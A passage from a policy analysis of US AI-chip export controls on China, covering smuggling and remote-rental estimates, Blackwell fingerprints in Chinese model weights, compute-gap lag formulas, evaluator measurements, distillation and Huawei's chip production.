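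Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first starts where chips leave legitimate supply chains. Its researchers added up every alleged diversion in indictments and investigative journalism, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and then scaled up the total to account for undetected smuggling. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for nearly nine tenths of the total before scaling. The scaling factor is largely a guess. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters detect about a quarter of the trade, a rate based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent.

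The second method multiplies the number of sellers inside China by the volume each one handles. Its inputs are also uncertain, because a seller might handle 200 chips a year or 12,000. The first method gives a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several cases appear on both lists and the method of counting sellers comes from CNAS. A third estimate, 452,000 H100-equivalents by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk, also builds on the CNAS figure for 2024. If the CNAS assumptions about sellers are wrong, all three estimates are off in the same direction.

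Estimates of how fast smuggling grew are more credible than estimates of its total size. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled computing power tripled from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, while the number of chips rose by only about two thirds, because buyers moved to Nvidia's newer, more powerful Blackwell chips. Demand for smuggled chips also jumped when the United States blocked the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China, between April and July 2025. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips entered China in those months.

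Researchers who rely only on documents find far less smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit trade through public records, identified 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought over about six months, and 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. It considers these figures almost certainly too low because they include only chips named in documents. By contrast, Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* reports that a September 2026 Epoch AI analysis found trade figures consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled through Malaysia in fifteen months. Trade figures can show that chips went missing between borders, but they don't identify the buyer.

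Buyers pay more for smuggled chips. According to Epoch AI, restricted servers can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and one broker's order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million works out at $50,000 a chip. James Sanders of CNAS told The Cipher Brief that controls on advanced chips remain effective despite the current level of smuggling, because they make AI development much more expensive for China. That is a fair argument about companies that need tens of thousands of chips, but a weaker one about an army or intelligence service that needs a few hundred and doesn't mind the price.

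### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed case

Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so enforcement has to catch them before they arrive. In the largest American case, made public in March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American maker of AI data-centre servers, and two other people with conspiring to divert Nvidia servers to China. The servers were worth $2.5 billion and shipped in 2024 and 2025. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the indictment does not name the company. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026).

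The quantity is uncertain even in this case. Prosecutors explicitly trace about $510 million of servers to China and say that most of the rest also went there, so Epoch AI puts the amount that went to China at between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

Other cases are much smaller. A second federal case that month involved $170 million, according to *AI Chip Smuggling*, published by the British research institute BISI. In another, the defendant's plea deal covered 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. Prosecutors in a further case said 400 older A100 chips went to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more attempts by the same group, one involving 50 H200s. Singapore charged three people with fraud in 2025 over servers worth $390 million.

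Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, affects the totals more than any of these except Super Micro. It imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 chips. When Nvidia checked the company's sites, it could account for about 86,000. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000 have as much computing power as about 111,000 H100s, but its model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China, since chips can be missing from an inventory for other reasons.

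As of 17 November 2026 the Commerce Department had chosen not to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, a decision that drew criticism, as Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The new rule partly makes up for this, because a company such as Megaspeed, headquartered in Singapore, can no longer receive advanced chips there or in Malaysia without a licence.

Malaysia introduced its own export controls on American AI chips in 2025 and has begun seizing shipments. Reuters' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* describes 30 falsely declared servers that customs officers found in October 2026. The officers linked the servers to a syndicate behind at least five cases worth more than 100 million ringgit in total, far less than the $3 billion in Epoch AI's trade analysis.

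Money is part of the problem. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls. Sanders thinks Washington could cut chip smuggling to almost nothing if it required chips to report their location, a feature Nvidia has reportedly already built.

### How renting abroad became a main source of supply

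Unlike smuggling, renting computing power abroad can be done openly. For example, a data centre operator in Malaysia buys Nvidia chips for a site there and leases a cluster to a Chinese developer, whose engineers upload their data and run the training from China. Jacobs reports in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* that both companies shifted training of their latest models to Southeast Asia after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025. One cluster in Malaysia, which the Wall Street Journal reported was for ByteDance, has 36,000 Blackwell chips.

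Renting computing power abroad was generally legal because BIS had advised that its rules didn't cover it. The bureau could have restricted renting indirectly by attaching conditions to the chips' export licences, but Carnegie Endowment (2026) researchers note that it historically hadn't. They suggest this may have been deliberate. Renting lets American officials see what Chinese companies are doing, keeps those companies as customers of American firms, and gives them access that Washington can cut off. This is the main argument for renting over selling, and it works only if the government is willing to cut off access at some point.

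Estimates of how much computing power China rents have grown as renting has spread. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, expected remote access to provide about a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, Singh reports. The underlying numbers, given in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, are about 1 million H100-equivalents rented by Chinese companies out of a total of 4.6 million, and an expected 2.8 million out of 8.8 million in 2027. In May, King's (2026) *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* had argued that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be increasing China's computing power by more than 60 percent.

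ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published a week after the new rule, puts the rented share lower, at about a fifth of the total. But it notes that training the most advanced models takes very large clusters of good chips, and that rented clusters tend to be much bigger than those built from Chinese chips. It puts the rented share of the computing power China can use for such models at about a third, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

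On the Institute for Progress's forecast, China would have about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 if the November rule ended all renting, instead of 8.8 million, but still more than it has now. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that the rule could add about six months to the American lead if the Commerce Department enforces it, but doubts that it will. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the rule, and Commerce has to decide the licences.

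As written, the rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent computing power in Virginia, although ChinaTalk expects officials to clarify this. A sale to an American company operating in the United States isn't an export, even if the company has a foreign parent.

The first reported effects fit the rule's purpose. Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China," according to The Indian Express. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites two press reports that describe a surplus of computing capacity in Asian data centres and delays to new models at Zhipu, a Chinese developer that reportedly lost access to chips. These accounts come from the rule's first weeks, when existing operators still had time to apply for a licence, so they may reflect caution more than a lasting shortage.

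Some of the demand will probably go elsewhere, because a developer that loses a rented cluster has more reason to pay a smuggler's prices or buy from Huawei. DeepSeek was already planning to train its next generation of models mainly on Huawei chips in 2027.

### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

Most evidence of leakage concerns chips on their way to China. In November 2026 UnemploymentLabs, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, looked instead for evidence in finished open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download.

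Before training starts, software fills a model with random-looking numbers, which training then adjusts. A standard algorithm called Philox generates them from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. A chip spreads this work across its processing units, so the number of units determines where in the model each number ends up. Nvidia's older Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, have 132 units. Its Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, depending on the version.

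Training overwrites most of these numbers. But a model has a row of parameters for each word or symbol it can process, and if a symbol never appears in the training data, its row can survive unchanged. The researchers searched for a seed and a number of processing units that would reproduce such rows.

iXBT's *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, running the process on a physical Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows bit for bit. Another 16 rows matched closely, and training had partly altered the other 8. An H100 reproduced none of them. For the older DeepSeek-V3, an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, all 13 surviving rows matched on a rented Blackwell machine.

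Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper. The group also tested its method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise*.

The evidence that these models started out on Blackwell chips is therefore very strong. Coincidence can't explain hundreds of rows that match to the last bit, and the reversed result for DeepSeek-V3 shows that the method doesn't always point to Blackwell. The one alternative the researchers identified is an AMD chip, also restricted, configured unusually to imitate Blackwell's layout. They ruled it out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and consider it very unlikely for the other five.

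A developer could generate the starting numbers on Blackwell chips and train the model on other chips. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) quotes the researchers as writing that the fingerprint "supports, without proving" the conclusion that Blackwell chips also did the training. That inference is reasonable because few developers would have an obvious reason to split the work this way, but it depends on how companies usually work and not on the match itself.

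The match doesn't show where the chips were. A company that rented a cluster in Malaysia and one that smuggled the same machines into China would leave the same pattern. Mahadik explains in *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that Nvidia could export Blackwell chips to Malaysia, so legal renting would account for the result. Tom's Hardware makes the same point in *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*.

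In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, probably at its own data centre inside China, and would remove the technical signs of their use (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). In July the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios claimed that Moonshot had both acquired Blackwell servers and used others in Thailand, as Tom's Hardware reported. The fingerprints fit both claims, but neither official published evidence of where the chips were, and the weights can't provide it.

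The study rules out an earlier stockpile as an innocent explanation for Blackwell chips. DeepSeek bought many Nvidia chips before the bans tightened, which could explain Hopper chips in its data centres. But Blackwell appeared later, and nobody has reported a licence to sell it to these companies.

The researchers' estimates of scale are much less certain, as they acknowledge. Assuming that all the training used the same type of chip, they estimate that the five largest runs used about 12,000 Blackwell chips in total, including 4,500 for Kimi K3. Epoch AI's case list implies that one Blackwell is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the total is about 30,000 H100-equivalents, or 3 percent of what the Institute for Progress thinks Chinese companies rent. These figures cover only the final training runs, not failed experiments or the chips that serve users. Still, they suggest that the right company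 can train a leading Chinese model with a fairly small number of chips obtained despite the controls.

### China's computing power by source

No one has published a complete breakdown, but the estimates above can be combined. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025, including about 220,000 from H20s. In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that rented computing power made up more than a third of the total. If that total is the 2.8 million in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the rented part is at least 0.9 million. The last column uses the Institute for Progress forecast, made before the November rule, in which American designs provide about 65 percent of the total.

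| Source | Around the start of 2026 (million H100-equivalents) | End of 2027, without the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic | up to 1.0 | about 3.1 |
| Licensed | 0.2 or more | 2.9 together with smuggled |
| Smuggled | 0.66 (0.29 to 1.6) | included above |
| Rented | 0.9 or more | 2.8 |
| Total | 2.4 to 3.7 | 8.8 |

The domestic and licensed rows together come to about 1.2 million, though they overlap because some older legal imports could belong to either. ChinaTalk's own range for the total is wider, from 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second article in ChinaTalk estimated how much computing power China's AI services would need and also arrived at 2.8 million. That check is weak because the result depends heavily on the assumption that only 20 percent of China's chips are working at any moment. Assuming 10 percent would give 5.6 million, and assuming 30 percent would give 1.9 million.

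Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is about 3 percent of the world's stock, which implies a total stock of around 22 million H100-equivalents. Without smuggling or renting, the rest of the world would have had roughly 17 times as much AI computing power as China. With renting and the low estimate of smuggling, the ratio falls to about 8, and with the high estimate to about 5. Some of the computing power outside China is not American, so the US lead over China is smaller than these ratios.

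A defender of the controls who expects an early critical period would value even a ratio of 5, though it is far below what the rules imply on paper. The range from 5 to 8 matters more for deciding what to fix. If smuggling is near the low estimate, ending all renting would raise the ratio from 8 to about 14, while ending all smuggling would raise it only to 9 or 10. If smuggling is near the high estimate, ending all renting would raise the ratio from 5 to about 7, and ending all smuggling would raise it more. The November rule could therefore be the most valuable fix available or the second most valuable, depending on a detection rate that Epoch AI had to guess.

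Leakage leaves Huawei with a less protected market, which should partly reassure critics who fear that the controls will build up China's chip industry. But Beijing can protect that market itself. The Indian Express reports that Chinese regulators have withheld approval for large imports of the H200 and that about 600,000 of the chips are sitting in Hong Kong. In H100-equivalents, that is nearly as many as Epoch AI thinks smugglers delivered in two years. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended in October and has since stopped shipping them.

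## How far a shortage of computing power slows AI development

Even counting smuggled and rented chips, the rest of the world has perhaps five to eight times as much AI computing power as China. How much this slows Chinese developers depends on what they need the chips for and how far they can make up for the shortage with better methods.

### What AI companies use chips for

Researchers first run many experiments, smaller than the final training run, to find out which designs and data work. The final run produces the model that a company releases, and can occupy thousands of chips for months. After the release, the company needs chips to run the model for users.

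According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI companies spend more of their computing budgets on experiments than on final training runs. This is true even of MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers whose combined spending on computing power in 2025 was less than a tenth of Anthropic's.

A company short of chips will protect its final training run if it can, because that run produces the new model. UnemploymentLabs estimates that Kimi K3's training used 4,500 Blackwell chips, a tiny part of China's stock. Barath Harithas makes a broader version of this argument in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. He projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million, but thought these totals mattered less than whether China could gather enough chips for one developer. China could probably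 already match the largest American runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips. He expects concentrating chips this way to stop working when a single run needs millions, perhaps by 2030.

Users probably feel a shortage first, because their demand grows daily and a company can raise prices, limit use or delay a release at short notice. Experiments suffer next, but outsiders are less likely to notice because they don't see which ideas a team was unable to test. This order is an inference from companies' incentives, but it fits a May 2025 statement by Wang Qi, then a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* reports that he called limited computing resources the "most severe problem" and expected tighter controls to widen the gap with the United States in AI adoption.

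### Converting a compute gap into months

Suppose the leader's training runs grow by a factor of g every year, and the follower has 1/R of the leader's computing power, where R is the compute gap. The follower can then do today what the leader did when its own runs were R times smaller. The leader took t years to grow by that much, where g^t = R, so:

lag = ln R / ln g

If training runs grow fivefold a year, a fourfold gap is worth ln 4 / ln 5, or about 10 months.

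Methods also improve, so the same amount of computation trains a better model each year. If this efficiency grows by a factor of e per year, and both sides have the same methods, the lag becomes ln R / ln(g·e). With e at 3, the fourfold gap produces a lag of ln 4 / ln 15 years, or about 6 months. The follower's model is as far behind in quality as it would be without better methods, but the lag is shorter because the leader made that much progress in less time.

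Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power used to train models provide a check on these growth rates. By those estimates, training took 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, an increase of about 3.9-fold a year. Between OpenAI's own flagships, GPT-4 and GPT-5, the increase was only about 1.6-fold a year. Epoch AI labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. The threefold rate for efficiency is close to a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI researchers, who found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months.

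The table gives the lag in months for several gaps and growth rates.

| Compute gap | Runs grow 5x a year, methods don't improve | Runs 5x, efficiency 3x | Runs 3.9x, efficiency 3x | Runs 1.6x, efficiency 3x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| 8 | 16 | 9 | 10 | 16 |
| 16 | 21 | 12 | 14 | 21 |

In the middle two columns, each doubling of the gap adds only about three months of delay, so a control that halves China's computing power would set its developers back by about that much. The delay would be longer if training runs grew more slowly, because the leader would then take longer to achieve each doubling.

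ChinaTalk's estimate that the remote access rule would add about six months of lead looks high. If China lost the third of its computing power for training its best models that it rents, the computing gap would grow 1.5-fold. That would set China back about two months if training runs grow 5x a year and efficiency improves 3x a year. To be delayed six months, China would have to lose nearly three quarters of that computing power. A single company that trains almost entirely on rented clusters could lose that much, but such a loss is less plausible for the whole country.

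### What evaluators measured in 2026

The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *China's AI runs on American chips* says that the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power, but that Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. At the 5x and 3x rates, the formula gives a lag of 12 months for a 16-fold gap. For the ratios of 5 to 8 from the previous section, which include smuggled and rented chips, it gives 7 to 9 months, which is much closer to the reported lag.

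The measured lag varies with the evaluator and the task.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, open-weight models released since January 2026 were on average 4 months behind the best closed ones as of May. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, and the gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months.

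The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind American models. CAISI used a method from school examinations that gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance of success is σ(θ − δ), which rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases relative to difficulty. CAISI estimates all the θs and δs together, then finds when American models reached the same θ. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a difference that multiplies the odds of solving a task by more than ten.

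The same model looked only two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report. It scored 97 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 92 percent. On a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, the DeepSeek model scored 44 percent and Opus scored 60 percent. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so a sceptic might suspect it of choosing tests on which Chinese models do badly, but CAISI says it committed to its tests before seeing any results.

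*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, compares open and closed models only on hacking and related skills. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. In 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. It warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

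| Evaluator | Models and skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight, general | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese, general | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | about 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

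Estimates of the lag differ partly because of how it is calculated. New models arrive in jumps, so a follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 eight months earlier, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so the lag could be put at either eight months or five. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, instead fits a smooth line through each side's releases and compares the lines, which can give a different result. For example, the open-weight models that Epoch AI put four months behind trailed by 8 points. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress.

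These lags measure how long ago the leader had what the follower has now, whereas the lead is the time the follower still needs to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if both sides keep a steady pace. All the measurements are based on public releases, so they miss anything either side has not released.

### An open-weight lag is not a Chinese lag

The best open-weight models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese, so people often confuse how far open models lag behind closed ones with how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. But American companies publish weights too, including OpenAI with gpt-oss-120b and Google with its Gemma series, and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has done so since mid-2024.

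The open-weight lag would fall to zero if an American company published the weights of its best model tomorrow, even if China had made no progress. Chinese companies could download the model, but they would be no better at building one. A bank can use the open-weight lag to estimate how soon hackers anywhere may have a powerful tool without safeguards. The export controls are better judged by how far the best Chinese model, open or closed, lags behind the best American one, though even that lag is affected by whatever Chinese developers learned from American models.

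### Has the lag closed?

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites) in tests by the evaluator Arena. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported the result, and many people in Washington took the headline seriously. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

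A week later, government testers reported a much larger gap in hacking skills in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. When given 41 known flaws in the software that runs Chrome's web pages, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the strongest models did so about 20 times. Kimi K3 was still clearly better than GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader.

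Bloomberg Intelligence found that the score gap between the best Chinese and American models narrowed from 15 percent early in 2026 to 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The later scores on the LiveBench test were 81.1 and 83.4. A percentage gap on one test is hard to convert into months, especially near the top of the scale, where scores have little room to differ. Public tests also tend to overstate how well trailing models perform, because their developers can prepare for the tests. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap if the testers use outside hosting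 companies that run the open models poorly.

By late November, forecasts again pointed to a wider gap, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) cited a possible lag of nine months. The 2026 evidence supports a lag of roughly four to eight months on broad tests, with shorter and longer lags on narrow skills. It doesn't support the view that the lag has gone, or show the widening that CNAS (2025) expected in July 2025 if technical trends held and the controls increasingly limited China.

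### Can better algorithms replace chips?

In a finished model, better algorithms can easily substitute for more chips. A method that halves the arithmetic a model needs is worth as much as doubling the number of chips. The dispute is over how developers find such methods, because finding them takes both researchers and experiments.

Economists describe how well one input can stand in for another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Let K be the follower's computing power for experiments and L its research staff, both as a share of the leader's. If the two inputs count equally, which is an arbitrary choice, the follower's research output as a share of the leader's is:

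output = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

Suppose the follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L.)

| Elasticity | Output with the same number of researchers | Researchers needed to match the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 2.8 times as many |
| 1 | 32% | 10 times as many |
| 0.5 | 18% | no number is enough |

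If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is 2, China could make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power by hiring more people. But if it is 0.5, China's output never rises above a fifth of the leader's, however many people it hires, because its researchers spend their time waiting for chips.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated in 2025 how easily AI companies can substitute research labor for computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their baseline calculation put this elasticity of substitution above 1, but it fell below 1 when they measured each company's computing power relative to the size of the leading models of the time. The second calculation makes sense if methods have to be tested at close to full size to be trusted, since each test then needs more computing power every year. Data from four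 companies is too little to settle which calculation is right.

Epoch AI leans towards pessimism about the follower's chances. Testing whether an algorithm still works at larger scale often takes a lot of computing power. Some inventions also save more computing power in larger training runs, such as the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. OpenAI and Google, which both have many chips, developed the modern transformer-based language model, the first reasoning models and the scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with size. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of these ideas may not have needed much computing power.

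### Does scarcity breed efficiency?

DeepSeek is the best-known example used to argue that a shortage of computing power does little to slow AI development. Epoch AI estimates that training its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. OpenAI's o1, released a few months earlier, took roughly ten times as many, though that figure is a guess. DeepSeek also invented methods that others adopted, including multi-head latent attention, which cuts the memory a model needs while running, and GRPO, a way to train reasoning by trial and error that takes less computing power. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, nevertheless told an interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

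Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, argued that more efficient training methods were making hardware controls futile. Their main example is Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, released in November 2024 and trained on the H20, a chip Nvidia could still sell in China at the time. Tencent used a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each word. It also stored numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 and split the model across many chips with software that limits traffic between them.

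But the 16-bit format came from Google and the splitting software from Microsoft. American developers had these methods first and could use them on better chips. If both sides become twice as efficient, the compute gap between them stays the same.

The evidence that the controls caused the savings is also thin. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that Chinese research shifted after 2022 towards topics such as compressing models and running them efficiently. Around major American policy events, Chinese developers also made more copies of open language-model projects to work on. The increase was 0.143 copies per project per week for Chinese projects and 0.012 for American ones. The paper presents these patterns as an association. ChatGPT's release less than two months after the October 2022 rules gave everyone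 a reason to work on more efficient language models, although this alone wouldn't explain the stronger Chinese response.

Some savings help only the side that is short of computing power. A company with normal connections between its chips gains little by copying DeepSeek's workaround for the H800's slow connections. A company with few chips may also try riskier ideas, since it loses less in a failed run than a company whose runs are many times larger. These advantages reduce the handicap that the controls created, but neither gives the follower a lead.

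Copying is faster than inventing, but it still takes time. Within seven months of Google DeepMind announcing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it, scoring about 80 on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. Several companies released reasoning models within months of o1. But even a follower who learned every secret on release day would need perhaps three months to train a new model, while the leader kept working. Epoch AI adds that the leader can also copy the follower, and more easily if the follower publishes its weights.

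### Distillation

A follower can also learn from the leader's model. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Strictly, the term means training on the probabilities the stronger model assigns to every possible next word, which outsiders normally can't see, but most people now also use it for training on the answers.

Distillation takes little data. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to distill R1 into smaller models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and MiniMax's alleged 10 million exchanges might have given it 100 billion tokens. Investigators for the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Neither Anthropic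 nor the committee, which campaigns against Chinese models, is neutral, and the alleged number of exchanges doesn't show how much the resulting models improved.

How well distillation works depends on the size of the student, the model trained on a stronger model's outputs. On a set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek's R1 scored 97.3 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3, and one with 1.5 billion scored 83.9. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the same three models scored 71.5, 62.1 and 33.8. A company that is behind can save a lot of computing power through distillation if it wants one narrow skill. Across many skills, Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a company's computing power go several times further, though not ten times.

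If distillation lets the follower get k times as much out of its chips, the lag becomes ln(R/k) / ln(g·e). At the 5x and 3x rates, a tenfold gap produces a lag of 10 months without distillation and about 5 months if k is 3. Together with rented and smuggled chips, this reduction would be more than enough to explain why the measured lag is shorter than the lag calculated from the official compute gap.

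The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation also explains why Kimi K3 did well at front-end coding but poorly at hacking. The public versions of the American models have safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, which CAISI had to switch off to test the models at full strength. A company that distils the public versions would get few good examples of hacking to learn from.

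Distillation helps the follower narrow the gap but not overtake the leader, because there is nothing to distil until the leader releases a model. American companies can also detect and block bulk users, or sell their best models only to customers they trust. Training a model to reason well still takes a lot of trial and error on the follower's own chips. If the current crackdown on distillation succeeds, k falls towards 1 and the chip controls become more effective, even if the chip rules stay the same.

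### The best model and the number of copies

A shortage of computing power also limits how much work China's models can do once they are built. A sixteenfold compute gap puts China about a year behind America in model quality, because America's training runs grow so fast. That growth doesn't narrow the gap when chips are running models for users, so at equal efficiency America can do sixteen times as much work.

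Chinese models seem cheap to run, but prices are a poor measure of how many chips a model needs. UK AISI estimated from developers' advertised prices that one of its long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But American companies charge high margins on their best models, while Chinese companies are in a price war that, according to Bloomberg Intelligence, could leave the whole industry unprofitable until 2030. In a fairer comparison, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro against GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found that DeepSeek's model cost between 53 percent less and 41 percent more, depending on the test. An advantage of at most about two to one would leave most of a 5-, 8- or 16-fold gap in computing power.

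Chips are only one reason for the difference in use. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the difference to both the export controls and a lack of capital. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, 80,000 Hours reports. With more chips, the Chinese companies could serve more users, but they would still need customers willing to pay.

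Chinese developers can avoid part of this shortage by releasing open-weight models, which users run on their own hardware. A company in Brazil can run Moonshot's Kimi on Nvidia chips in São Paulo without drawing on China's chip supply. This helps China compete for influence abroad, but factories, hospitals and government offices inside China still need chips in China or rented access to chips elsewhere, which Washington is now trying to cut off.

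## How fast China is replacing the restricted chips and tools

If Washington cuts off rented computing power, China will depend more on the chips it can make itself. How fast that supply grows largely determines H in the simple model, and so whether and when the controls backfire. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker in this effort, will make about 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. Each Ascend is much less powerful, so Huawei's output will provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

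China is much further along in some parts of the production chain than in others.

### Chip design

Huawei's engineers are good, but they have to design chips that China's factories can make. Their flagship for 2026, the Ascend 950, contains two processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) of about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the previous year's 910C. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies because a less mature factory spoils too many large ones.

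As a result, the newer chip is weaker than the 910C. It does a quadrillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, for a TPP of 8,000, compared with about 12,000 for the 910C and 15,800 for Nvidia's H200.

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia links 72 chips so that any of them can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384, and the company designed its newer SuperPoD for up to 8,192. At that size, distant chips share connections that can get congested, so the software has to keep most of the traffic between nearby chips. Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei competes best, but Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show how well its systems work. The SuperPoD it exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation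 Ascend NPUs*.

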